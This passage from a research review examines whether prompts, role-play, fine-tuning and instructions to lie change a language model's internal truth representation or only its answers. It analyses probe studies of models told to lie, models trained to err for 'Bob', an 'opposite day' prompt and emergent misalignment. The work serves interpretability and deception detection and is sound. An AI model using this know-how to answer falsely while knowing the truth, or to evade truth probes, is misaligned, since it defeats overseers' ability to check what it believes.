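Swaps along random directions had almost no effect, but the stricter controls had more. The experimenters built these from real differences between the model's activations, with the part along s removed. In Qwen, the authority direction had seven times the effect of the best control of one such kind. In Llama, its margin over that kind of control was only 1.2, and in OLMo the difference was marginal. The case for a specific authority signal is therefore good in Qwen and tentative in the other two models.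 Even in Qwen, either the signal spans more than one direction or something else contributes to the effect. Adding a second direction at each layer roughly doubled the effect on held-out color facts, but second directions built from shuffled authority labels had at least as large an effect in all 99 attempts.

### A signal that is easy to read and hard to use

A general switch should work for any subject matter. To test this in Qwen, Shih and colleagues added a second task about what objects are made of, then used a direction from one task to swap values on the other. The table gives the closure in percent. The figure for colors on colors comes from a separate run and differs slightly from the 68% above.

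| Direction estimated on | Closure on color questions | Closure on material questions |
|---|---|---|
| Colors | 73.6 | 8.5 |
| Materials | 21.4 | 57.4 |

Directions from one task worked much worse on the other, but the values along them transferred better. When the experimenters kept the direction for materials but inserted values from color prompts, they closed 68% of the gap on material questions. They closed only 8% when they scrambled which values came from high-authority prompts. Average values worked about as well as values from individual prompts. Both tasks seem to use a similar high or low setting but encode it along different directions in activation space. Minder and colleagues found a direction that transferred better, working on new sets of questions. They had trained it specifically to change the answer, though, so it may capture a part of the mechanism that the authority direction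 misses.

The result that is hardest to explain came from a test with facts about US states and about countries. An authority direction found in one domain separated high-authority from low-authority prompts in the other with an AUROC between 0.995 and 1. Yet swapping values along that direction at a single layer changed the share of answers taken from the passage by at most 0.014 one way and 0.038 the other. Changing the prompt's wording changed that share by 0.454 for countries and 0.492 for states. Adding redundant text to the prompt reduced the effects of wording to 0.120 and 0.065, while about 90% of the authority signal remained.

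The edits may have been weakened because the direction came from another domain and because the experimenters changed only one layer at a time, which also had a smaller effect in the color task. So the test doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, but it does show that an experimenter can read a property almost perfectly in a place where editing it makes almost no difference. Likewise, the high AUROCs of truth probes don't establish that the answer depends on the truth direction.

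It is also uncertain how much the wording matters outside such tests. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites earlier findings that assertive framing makes models follow a text more often in controlled settings but is almost uncorrelated with whether they use real-world documents.

### What Alice believes about the cup

The opinion framing calls for a slightly different switch, between what someone thinks and what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied this with short texts that give an object one color in reality and another in a painting, a dream, the past or somebody's belief. For instance, the cup is blue in reality, but Alice believes it is green. When the text mentioned the cup again, a simple classifier could read both colors from the activation. For the painting version in Qwen2.5-3B, it identified the real color with 0.96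 accuracy and the painted one with 0.94, compared with 0.25 for guessing among the four colors.

Steele and colleagues then trained a small set of directions to control which color the model reports, using the same kind of patching that produced the intent subspace. Directions trained on one type of context, such as a hypothetical, also worked on the others, including belief. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on the type of context used in training, their effect on the other types was 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. All three models passed the threshold of 0.7 that the researchers had set in advance for a shared mechanism, though Qwen and Falcon3-3B did so only narrowly.

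In related work on belief, the same researchers found that the model stores the real color and the believed color in largely the same format, and that separate directions at the question determine which one it reads out. The selection view would predict something similar for Bob and the Eiffel Tower. But in the belief work, the text states both colors. In a knowledge conflict, one of the two answers comes from the weights, so the model may not store "Paris" alongside "Rome" the way it stores two colors from neighboring sentences.

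Another experiment tested whether changing the color a model reports also changes its reasoning about that color. The models learned from the prompt that blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen, an edit that changed the reported color in every case never changed the recipient. A different edit changed the recipient every time and the reported color in 32% of cases. Qwen could therefore report one color and reason with another. In Falcon3, the edit for the reported color also changed the recipient about half the time. Nobody has shown that a source instruction acts like the edit for the reported color, but if it does, the selection view is right about more than the final word, because the model's further reasoning would keep using the old value.

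### From a switch to an unchanged representation of truth

Supporters of the selection view cannot conclude from such a switch that the representation of truth stays the same. Neither Minder and colleagues nor Shih and colleagues applied a truth probe, so their experiments leave open whether truth scores change.

We can partly predict how steering would change a truth probe's score at layer 16. Let w be the probe's unit-length weight vector. Changing the steering from −6 to +6 adds 12u to the activation h, so the probe score w · (h − m) changes by 12(w · u). If u and w are at right angles, the score stays the same. With a cosine of 0.1 it rises by 1.2, and with a cosine of 0.5 it rises by 6, enough to move a statement from −2 to +4, on the true side. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016, which would change the score by about 0.2. But u and w are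 not random, since both concern whether the model should go along with a claim. Minder and colleagues do not give the angle between them.

The change would also be the same for every statement, so at layer 16 itself the switch can produce only the common shift from the toy model, which doesn't change the ranking of statements or the AUROC. "Rome" could move above "Paris" on the truth scale only if later layers responded differently to different statements after the switch moved. They might well do so, because layer 24 brings in different content depending on the switch's setting.

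A written instruction does more than move the switch. It adds words to the prompt, and those words can change the activation in any of the other 4,095 dimensions. Swapping the component along u shows that this component is enough to flip most answers, but not what the other components do. The truth direction could rotate under "Only listen to the context" without affecting the answer, and the patching experiments would give the same results.

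The order of the prompt could also make the representation look more stable than it is. In these prompts the passage comes first, then the instruction, then the question. A probe applied to a sentence in the passage would give identical scores under both instructions because the instruction comes later. A useful test needs to put the statement the model assesses after the instruction.

Authority raises a different difficulty because it is partly about truth. "Ignore the context" leaves open whether the passage is right, but "definitely" and "unverified rumor" are evidence about that, and a sensible reader would think a claim more likely after "definitely" than after "unverified rumor". The authority direction could therefore encode something like "use this source" or "this claim is probably true". If it encodes the second, the swaps that Shih and colleagues performed changed the model's assessment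 of the grass's color, and the answer changed as a result. Estimating the direction from true claims doesn't rule this out, because a true claim can also look more or less certain. A truth probe would help, but not conclusively. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) notes that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and "purple" is a more likely word after someone has insisted on it.

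Opponents of the selection view have drawn an equally hasty conclusion. *Simulated Adoption* (2026) gave three models supposed new discoveries that contradicted what they had learned. The score for the correct answer collapsed in the late layers, often to zero or below. The paper takes this as proof that the model reorganizes its internal representation rather than merely adopting the new claim at the output. But the score measures how strongly the model favors a word as its next output. If a switch selects the answer from the passage, the score for the answer from memory will fall just before the output, whether or not the model's representation of truth changes. Adarsh and colleagues offer better grounds for doubting the selection view, since they found that their difference vectors usually changed more with relevant passages than with random text, although they varied only the passage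 and not the instruction.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) come closer to the missing measurement in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. They placed a false fact in the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation. They then translated middle-layer activations into words with a Jacobian lens, a refined version of the logit lens, and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up. In the original Qwen3-8B, these words came up far more strongly than when the prompt contained no fact. When the model went along with the false fact, it nearly always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. Both findings fit the selection view, in which a model can use a claim without representing it as true.

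Sutradhar and Roger also fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of other false facts, each document preceded by its fact. Given a new false fact in the same position, the fine-tuned model usually acted on it without mentioning the prompt, and the words for falsity appeared no more often than for a true fact. Two models can therefore follow the same false text even though only one shows an internal sign of disbelief. This matters for the intent subspace because Minder and colleagues located it in a model they had fine-tuned to follow passages on request. Their training probably didn't have the same effect, since it was much lighter and rewarded the answer from memory as often as the answer from the passage, but they did not check.

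Both halves of the comparison have weaknesses. The original model rarely acts as though a false fact were true, so the main measurement used answers written by the fine-tuned model as its input. Some of the falsity words may appear because the original model would not have produced that text, although Sutradhar and Roger report similar results from the prompt alone. They also fitted the lens on the original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned one, as with a transferred probe. The fine-tuned model may have stopped marking the fact as false, or it may still mark it along a direction that the lens can't detect.

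## Truth probes that hold steady while the answers change

If an instruction changes only a model's answers, a truth probe should give much the same scores with and without the instruction. Four teams have looked for this pattern by reading models' activations while getting them to answer wrongly. One team misled the models with bad examples, another trained them to make mistakes for someone named Bob, a third ordered them to lie, and the fourth had them answer as Charles Darwin.

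### A prefix of wrong answers

The oldest of these experiments comes from the paper that introduced CCS. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and saved the activation for each version. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. The probe turns the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and the fitting procedure minimizes the average over all questions of

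[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The loss uses no labels. Its first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term is small only if one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

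Burns and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to imitate text will tend to follow a run of wrong answers with more wrong answers, even if it has learned the right ones. They therefore put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of each test question. This had little effect on most of their six models. The exception was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

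According to a footnote in the paper, a prefix of correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way as a prefix containing mistakes. UnifiedQA may therefore have given worse answers because the kind of prompt was unfamiliar, rather than because it imitated the mistakes. This weakens the apparent evidence that the model still represents the right answers while giving worse ones.

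The result also depends on which part of the model the probe reads. UnifiedQA consists of an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which writes the answer. CCS's accuracy held steady on the encoder's activations but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder's, about as much as the accuracy of the model's answers. Both results are consistent with the selection view, since its supporters expect the damage to occur near the output.

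A third problem, specific to CCS, is that its loss stays the same if "true" and "false" trade places, so the method separates statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each test set under whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. If the prefix had reversed every truth value, they would have counted an accuracy of 16% as 84%. Their test could have detected a loss of the distinction between true and false, but not a complete reversal.

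### Bob and the Northern hemisphere

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, produced wrong answers more reliably by training models to give them. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of twelve sets of questions, creating 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob.

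Bob's mistakes follow rules. In arithmetic, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he would call "38 + 25 = 73" true. In geography, he confuses north with east. If the prompt asks whether Bob thinks Sydney is in the Northern Hemisphere, the quirky model should say yes, because Sydney lies east of Greenwich.

Mallen and colleagues looked for context-independent knowledge, their term for representations of knowledge that persist in contexts where they had trained the model to output something else. They trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. With Alice, as with the allies in Jayabahu's experiment, a probe could learn to track either the truth or the model's answer. With Bob, the truth and the model's answer can differ, so the test shows which one the probe tracks.

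Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (A − A_floor) / (A_ceil − A_floor).

Here A is the probe's AUROC, scored against the truth. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts. A PGR of 1 means the probe tracks the truth in Bob's contexts as well as the ceiling probe does in Alice's, and 0 means it does no better than the floor probe.

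The best probe, a logistic regression on pairs of true and false answers, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder version, Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. It recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts did better, reaching 0.862 on the hard questions in the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice.

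The models seem to have worked out the truth even where they didn't need it for the answer they were about to give. Bob's mistake about hemispheres doesn't require knowing a city's latitude, yet the best probe recovered 91% of the gap on those questions. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, Bob only checks for words such as "not" and "never", and the probe recovered 98%. The arithmetic results are weaker evidence, because a model can't raise the first digit of a sum without first working out the sum. The probe recovered 92% for addition and 94% for subtraction.

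The training may explain why. Each model had to answer the same kinds of questions correctly for Alice, which favored keeping the correct calculation, and perhaps little in the training favored switching it off for Bob. The number of weights trained mattered less. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best probe's score in the harder test fell only from 76% to 69%.

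In later layers, however, probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. To avoid these layers, the experimenters used the earliest layer where a probe performed nearly as well on Alice's questions as in the best layer. This rule doesn't require Bob's data, though they adopted it after seeing that middle layers transferred better.

Another of their experiments shows that Bob's name affects the probe scores. They recorded the scores from all layers on Alice's easy questions and built a detector that measures how far a new question's scores depart from the usual pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of about 0.94. If the name had no effect on the scores at any layer, the detector would have done no better than chance.

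The reverse transfer is harder to explain with the selection view alone. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts didn't switch to the model's answers in Alice's contexts. Bob's rule may therefore have a separate, lasting representation alongside the truth, consistent with the coexistence view.

CCS did less well in these experiments. It recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when fitted on Alice's easy ones, but 15% when fitted on both sets together, which is how someone without labels would use it. On the Mistral-7B models, varying the style and wording of the prompts reduced its recovery from 67% to −1%, while logistic regression held up. The steadiness that Burns and colleagues reported for UnifiedQA is therefore a poor guide to how well CCS works on a mixture of contexts.

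### Orders to lie

A prompt can make a model give false answers without any fine-tuning. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" with "True" or "False". The truthful prompt described an honest assistant that must assess the statement correctly, the deceptive prompt described a dishonest assistant that must assess it incorrectly, and the neutral prompt described only an assistant. The table gives the percentage of factually correct answers on simple affirmative statements for five of their seven models.

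| Model | Neutral | Truthful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.1 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1 | 97.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2 | 99.5 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6 | 97.1 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0 | 96.1 | 92.2 |

Only the first two models lied consistently, and Long and colleagues used them for the rest of the study. They trained probes at every layer on the activations at the last token before the answer. Under all three instructions, the probes predicted the answer the prompt called for with high accuracy, which peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues conclude that the factual signal remains when the model is told to lie, and that later layers change only the output word.

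That conclusion doesn't follow, because the probes were trained to predict the instructed output. When a model obeys an instruction to lie, that output is the reverse of the truth. If a probe with weight vector w separates true statements from false ones, a probe with weight vector −w predicts the reversed labels equally well. High accuracy under the deceptive prompt shows only that the model's activations still fall into two groups. A refitted probe would do well whether the truth representation was unchanged, inverted or turned to a new direction. It could also do well by detecting that the model is about to write "False", since it reads the activations at the token just before the answer.

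Long and colleagues base their conclusion on the claim that a single boundary predicts the instructed label under all three prompts, but they fitted a separate probe for each prompt. If one fixed boundary did predict "True" for the Tokyo statement under the truthful prompt and "False" under the deceptive one, the statement's representation must have crossed it. That would be evidence against an unchanged representation, at least along that direction. A better test would train a probe on factual labels under the truthful prompt and apply it under the deceptive one, to see whether the Tokyo statement stays on the true side.

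The negated statements also help narrow down what a probe is using. When told to lie about sentences containing "not", Llama-3.1-8B still gave the correct answer 32% of the time. If a probe predicts the false answer the model was told to give more often than the model gives it, the probe must be using something other than the word the model is about to produce.

Other evidence in the same paper points towards a change in the representation. Long and colleagues passed the activations through sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They averaged the features over each set of statements and compared the averages between prompts. In Llama, the averages for the truthful and neutral prompts stayed nearly parallel at every layer, with a cosine above 0.95, and shared over 80% of their active features. Between the truthful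 and deceptive prompts, both measures dropped sharply from about layer 10 to layer 15 or 16. In layer 16, one feature was active almost exclusively under the truthful prompt.

Long and colleagues take this to mean that the deceptive prompt reshapes the model's internal truth axis. However, averaging over true and false statements together is a poor way to detect such a change. In a balanced set, the differences between the two groups mostly cancel out, leaving the instruction's effect on all statements alike, which is the third coordinate in the toy model. A feature that represents "this prompt asks for lies" would produce the same drop.

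The location of the drop fits this reading. Minder and colleagues changed which source Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used by patching layers 12 to 16, almost the same layers where the drop occurs. An instruction to lie and an instruction to ignore the passage may both take effect there, before the model has selected a word.

### Darwin and the aether

The fullest test so far is by Sturgeon, Africa and Black in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play fifteen historical characters. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each character, they collected statements that are false today, some that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and some on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A probe that tracks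 present-day truth should score both kinds alike, whichever character the model is playing.

They induced the characters in several ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- In-context examples gave up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name.
- Fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure, trained the model on a written description of the character's outlook and then on self-descriptions in that character's voice.

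For comparison, they trained a model on bad medical advice. Narrow training like this can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

With a system prompt, the model identified itself as the assigned character in all 25 answers tested for each character. With 32 in-context examples, it did so about half the time. The experimenters trained their probe on plain true and false statements. They then read it at the last token of each test statement, which came after the system prompt or examples, so the character could affect the score.

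Raw probe scores vary with the format of the prompt, so Sturgeon and colleagues converted them to a common scale. With s_F and s_T as the average scores of known false and true statements, a score s becomes

z = (s − s_F) / (s_T − s_F),

which is 0 for a typical falsehood and 1 for a typical truth. The lift of a set of statements is its average z after the intervention minus its average z before. For system prompts and in-context examples, the experimenters used the original probe. After any training they used a refitted one.

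They report that system prompts and in-context examples changed the truth scores very little, but they plot these changes without giving the values. The table gives their numerical results for the trained versions of Llama, along with two tests of behavior. In one, they had the model assert a false claim and then told it that many experts disagree. In the other, they asked a further question whose answer depends on the claim.

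| Training | Lift in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model talked like Darwin but usually backed down about the aether, and its truth scores had hardly changed. Statements that the characters would have believed scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were true both then and now. Role-play had raised the first score by only 0.05, so most of it was there beforehand, probably because superseded theories sound more plausible than the falsehoods used to set the scale's zero.

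The rows are not perfectly comparable. Elsewhere, the paper gives the Open Character Training value, +0.124, as a difference between believed and rejected falsehoods rather than as a plain lift. The emergent misalignment value comes from a different set of statements, which deny atrocities or praise the people behind them. Still, the emergent misalignment result matters for the selection view because it shows that this kind of probe can detect a change in truth scores when one occurs. The result doesn't depend on refitting the probe either. Emergent misalignment turned the truth direction to a cosine of 0.58 with the original, yet on statements denying atrocities the original probe found a larger lift (+0.48) than the refitted one (+0.29).

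### A gap of 0.86

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a measure, the protection gap, that seems to contradict all this. For each character, they took the change in probe score for statements the character would have believed and subtracted the change for statements the character would have rejected. Under system prompts the gap was +0.86, and it was positive for all fifteen characters. On a scale from false to true, a gap of that size would cover nearly the whole distance.

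The paper gives no unit for this number, but it is almost certainly in raw probe scores, not on the 0 to 1 scale. In the same results, the gap after fine-tuning is +0.93, but on scales calibrated with true and false statements it is +0.08 in one layer and within 0.04 of zero in another. For Qwen3-8B, tested in the same way, the calibrated gap under system prompts was only +0.033. Raw scores are log odds, so a difference of 0.86 multiplies the odds by about 2.4, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 21%.

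The gap is the difference between two changes, so it can be positive even when both scores fall. In layer 30, a system prompt lowered the scores of every category of statement, true or false. Falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the aether for Darwin, fell by 0.91, while those the character would have rejected fell by 1.88. These figures deserve some caution, because Sturgeon and colleagues found that the probe in this layer no longer separated plain true statements from false ones once they were put in chat format. In layer 56, where the +0.86 comes from, the probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.92, and there too the believed falsehoods stayed close to the rejected ones.

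So the protection gap is compatible with shallow role-play, but it counts against the strictest version of the selection view. If the role had no effect on the truth representation, or shifted all statements equally, the gap would be zero. Its size doesn't track how deeply a model has taken on a role, since Open Character Training had a smaller raw gap (+0.56) than a system prompt did. The gap also doesn't come entirely from the particular character. With in-context examples, the gap in layer 30 was 0.88 for facts about the right person, 0.67 for facts about other historical people and about 0.35 for unrelated encyclopedia facts.

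The general fall in truth scores has more than one possible explanation. Joshi et al. (2024) propose that truth can be read from activations because training text comes from truthful and untruthful groups of writers, and a model learns to infer which group a text comes from. If so, a character from 1882 might lower the scores of all statements by seeming a less reliable source. A longer prompt could also lower the scores by moving the activations away from those the probe was trained on.

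A steady score can also mislead if the probe no longer works properly in the new context. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports this problem, though it studied directions for traits such as assertiveness rather than truth. Extracting the directions again under prompted personas gave different ones, and the original probes varied in how well they worked. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.92 in chat format, which is some reassurance, but that check used plain facts and was not run while the model was playing Thucydides.

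Behavior can't easily settle what the probes leave open. The LessWrong post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures don't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is playing the part of a believer. A model that defends the aether under pressure may still be playing a part. The post suggests testing harmful beliefs, which a model might refuse to act out. The atrocity denials are harmful, but a model that has become malicious may no longer refuse. Sturgeon and colleagues did find some agreement between probe scores and behavior. Models fine-tuned on a character defended statements about 7% of the time when the probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above.

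### From Bob and Darwin to a passage about Rome

Of the three source instructions, the opinion framing is the one these results apply to most directly. The quirky models' questions about cities begin "Does Bob think that", which is nearly the same wording, and probes could still read the truth about the city while the model answered for Bob. A system prompt for Darwin likewise asks for someone else's view. By analogy, a model that answers "Rome" when asked for Bob's opinion might still represent "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" on the false side of its truth direction. But the quirky models learned Bob's errors in fine-tuning, and Llama learned Darwin's views in training. Neither prompt contained a text arguing for the false claim.

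Unlike an order to lie, the passage instruction doesn't require the model to work out the truth. A model that must answer incorrectly has to work out the correct answer in order to avoid it, but a model told to "only listen to the context" can copy "Rome" from the passage without ever working out where the tower is. Burns and colleagues point out that their method requires a model to actively evaluate the truth of an input, not just be capable of it. A truth probe could therefore become less accurate under the passage instruction even if the model's knowledge is intact. The hemisphere questions suggest that models sometimes work out truths they don't need, but those models had been trained on the same questions for Alice.

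A passage can also be evidence about what is true. A document about the Eiffel Tower might be right, whereas being asked to speak as Darwin gives a model no reason to think that the aether exists. Studies of whole conversations, some of which inverted a model's factuality scores, already suggest that probes do not generally hold steady. The four teams also read their probes at different tokens, which may partly explain the disagreement.

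One of the quirky data sets comes close to a knowledge conflict. Its science questions include a supporting passage, and Bob accepts any proposed answer that appears in it, while Alice accepts only the correct one. Bob is in effect following a crude instruction to answer from the passage. But the models trained on these questions answered almost the same way for Bob as for Alice, so a probe had little difference to recover. The passages were also meant to support the correct answers rather than contradict them.

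## The view that instructions change the truth representation

The best evidence that an instruction can change how a model represents truth comes from two sets of experiments from 2026. In one, placing a short question before a plain statement rotated the truth direction by nearly 90 degrees. In the other, telling a model that it was opposite day made its truth scores higher for false answers than for true ones. Neither set involved a passage that contradicts the model's memory, so both apply only by analogy to instructions about which source to use.

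### Nine tasks and one question

Poulis and colleagues tested how far a truth direction found in one setting carries over to others. They used nine sets of statements of increasing difficulty, six about cities and three about arithmetic. They took F0 to F2 in the table below from Marks and Tegmark and created the other six. Half the statements in each set are false.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Example of a true statement |
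|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Boston is in the United States. |
| F1 | One fact, negated | The city of Boston is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly two of these are in Germany: Munich, Dortmund. |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly two of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
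| F5 | Two counts over six cities | As F4, with a second country |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

For each task, they trained one probe per layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the bare statements. They trained a second set of probes with "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. In three other prompts, they asked whether the statement was true or false, or whether the model could evaluate it. All four instructed prompts end with "Answer:", and the probe always reads the last token.

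Probes trained on bare statements and probes trained on statements with instructions had low cosine similarity in most layers, even for simple facts such as Boston's location. But probes trained under differently worded instructions pointed in similar directions. One of those prompts calls for "True" or "False" and another for "Yes" or "No", so the shared direction can't simply represent one particular output word.

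On simple facts (F0 to F2), the refitted probes were almost perfect by the middle layers, with or without the question. On the counting tasks, the question made truth readable later (F3) or lowered the AUROC (F4 and F5). On the arithmetic tasks A1 and A2, the AUROC jumped at a particular layer for bare sums, but after the question it climbed slowly and peaked only in the final layers.

Transferred probes did worse. On arithmetic, a probe trained on bare sums lost much of its accuracy after the question, mainly in the layers where the truth of a bare sum first becomes readable. The harder factual tasks had similar losses. But on F0 and F1, the tasks most like a statement about the Eiffel Tower, the old probe failed in only a few layers and then recovered, even though the new probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to its own.

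The question also helped arithmetic probes transfer to facts about cities. They did poorly without it but sorted F0 to F2 almost perfectly with it, as if the model now represented the correctness of a sum and of a city's location in the same way. But no instruction fixed transfer to the counting tasks. Without an instruction, a probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of about 1.0 on its own task but 0.6 on F4, and a probe trained on A2 reached only about 0.65 on A3. In the Gemma-2 models, the question mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks to the simple facts instead, so the effect varies by model family.

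### How much a right angle proves

Many different directions can separate the same true and false statements. Suppose every true statement has the activation (2, 2) and every false one (−2, −2). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly, and their cosine is 0. If an instruction made the first number noisier, a newly trained probe would rely more on the second, although the averages for true and false statements had not changed. Real activations have many more dimensions, so even more directions can work. Each F0 probe that Poulis and colleagues trained had 4,096 weights but only 1,116 training statements, so it could fit almost any assignment of labels to them. The probes' accuracy on held-out statements shows that they found a real difference between true and false statements, but it does not rule out other directions that also separate them.

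This objection can't explain everything, because if the fitting procedure picked directions more or less arbitrarily, probes trained under different instructions would also disagree with each other, and they don't. However, the instructed prompts all share the ending "Answer:" as well as having an instruction, and the bare statements have neither.

Poulis and colleagues directly tested the effect of the prompt's ending. Changing the colon to a full stop, so that both prompts ended with the same token, made almost no difference, but removing the word "Answer" made a large difference. When "Is the following correct?" came before the statement and nothing came after it, the truth direction stayed closely aligned with the one for bare statements.

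That result counts against the view that the instruction changes the representation. The question comes before the statement, so it could have changed the activation at the statement's full stop, but the truth direction there hardly turned. The turn appeared only at a later position, just before the model answers. Probes trained at these two positions may differ because the model uses the positions for different purposes.

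Two further controls kept "Answer:" but replaced the question, one with "Read the following sentence" and the other with the nonsense "Green table running bright". Both also produced directions with low similarity to the bare ones in most layers, though not as low as with the questions about correctness. Some of the change in direction is therefore unrelated to assessing truth.

Neither control reproduced the better transfer from arithmetic to facts, which is the most convincing sign that the question itself affects the representation. But the arithmetic probe may transfer well because it has learned to detect that the model is about to agree. "Is the following correct?" makes "Yes" or "No" the natural next word for both sums and cities, while a line about a green table does not. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probe scores with the models' answers, so their results can't separate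 a direction for truth from a direction for agreement.

In their tests on bare statements, with no instruction in the prompt, probes trained on F0 had an AUROC near 0 on F1 in layers 4 to 10. They classified "The city of Boston is not in Australia" as false. A probe that had learned only whether a city and a country belong together would make this mistake. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, about 38% of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that flips for negated statements and about 9% along one that doesn't. At layer 12 the shares were about 33% each, and in later layers the second direction dominated. An inverted score can therefore come from a probe that never tracked truth, which is also the main worry about the opposite-day result.

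### Opposite day

The second set of experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers trained a logistic regression to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. They put each question to the model twice, once followed by the factual answer and once by a non-factual one, and read the activation after the answer. Let s(q, a) be the score of answer a to question q along the resulting direction. The margin score is

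M(q) = s(q, factual answer) − s(q, non-factual answer).

A positive margin means the direction ranks the two answers correctly. If the correct answer scores +3 and the incorrect one −2, the margin is 5. If a change of prompt lowers both scores by 4, to −1 and −6, the margin is still 5, so the common shift from the toy model does not affect it. If the scores instead become −2 and +1, the margin is −3 and the ranking has reversed.

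The opposite-day prompt is a short scripted conversation. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model complies by denying that it is opposite day, then answers two questions wrongly, claiming for example that all the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. After this, Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A factuality direction fitted on ordinary prompts inverted, and so did a direction separating ethical from unethical answers. The researchers found the same pattern in Qwen3 14B, though it was noisier, probably because that model could answer fewer of the questions correctly to begin with.

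If a source instruction had this effect, the strongest form of the representation view would be right. But the prompt also includes two wrong answers written as the model's own, and the directions inverted only after a few turns. The inversion may therefore be due as much to these examples as to the instruction.

A deeper problem is that the factual answer to an ordinary prompt is also the expected one, so a probe trained only on ordinary prompts could learn to detect either, and the two are opposites on opposite day. To separate them, the researchers fitted a new direction on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, always labelling statements by whether they are true in the real world. On opposite day, the statement that the Fortune 500 are US companies is factual but unexpected, so a probe that only detects expected answers would get it wrong.

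A probe can't get around this by also detecting which kind of prompt it is reading. Jayabahu makes the point for his game of allies and rivals, and the algebra is short. Let E be +1 for an expected answer and −1 for an unexpected one, and let R be +1 on ordinary days and −1 on opposite day. An answer is factual when E and R have the same sign. A linear score aE + bR + c would have to satisfy four conditions:

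- a + b + c > 0 (expected, ordinary day)
- −a − b + c > 0 (unexpected, opposite day)
- a − b + c < 0 (expected, opposite day)
- −a + b + c < 0 (unexpected, ordinary day)

Adding the first two gives c > 0, and adding the last two gives c < 0. No such score exists, so a linear probe that works on both kinds of day must use something else in the activations.

A single fixed direction separated fact from falsehood both in ordinary prompts and in opposite-day prompts, which ask the model to deny the facts. This helps anyone who wants to read truth from a model, but it weakens opposite day as evidence that the representation changes. The direction that did invert was one that mixed factuality with the expected answer. Supporters of the view need to find an inversion that remains when the two are separated.

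### Chakras and consciousness

The researchers gave Gemma scripts of long conversations in which it had either discussed whether it was conscious or gone along with a user's talk of chakras, which some spiritual traditions hold to be centres of energy in the body. Neither script contained an instruction to answer incorrectly. They then tested the model's answers and margins on general questions, questions about the model itself and questions about the topic of the conversation. The table gives the accuracy of its answers in percent.

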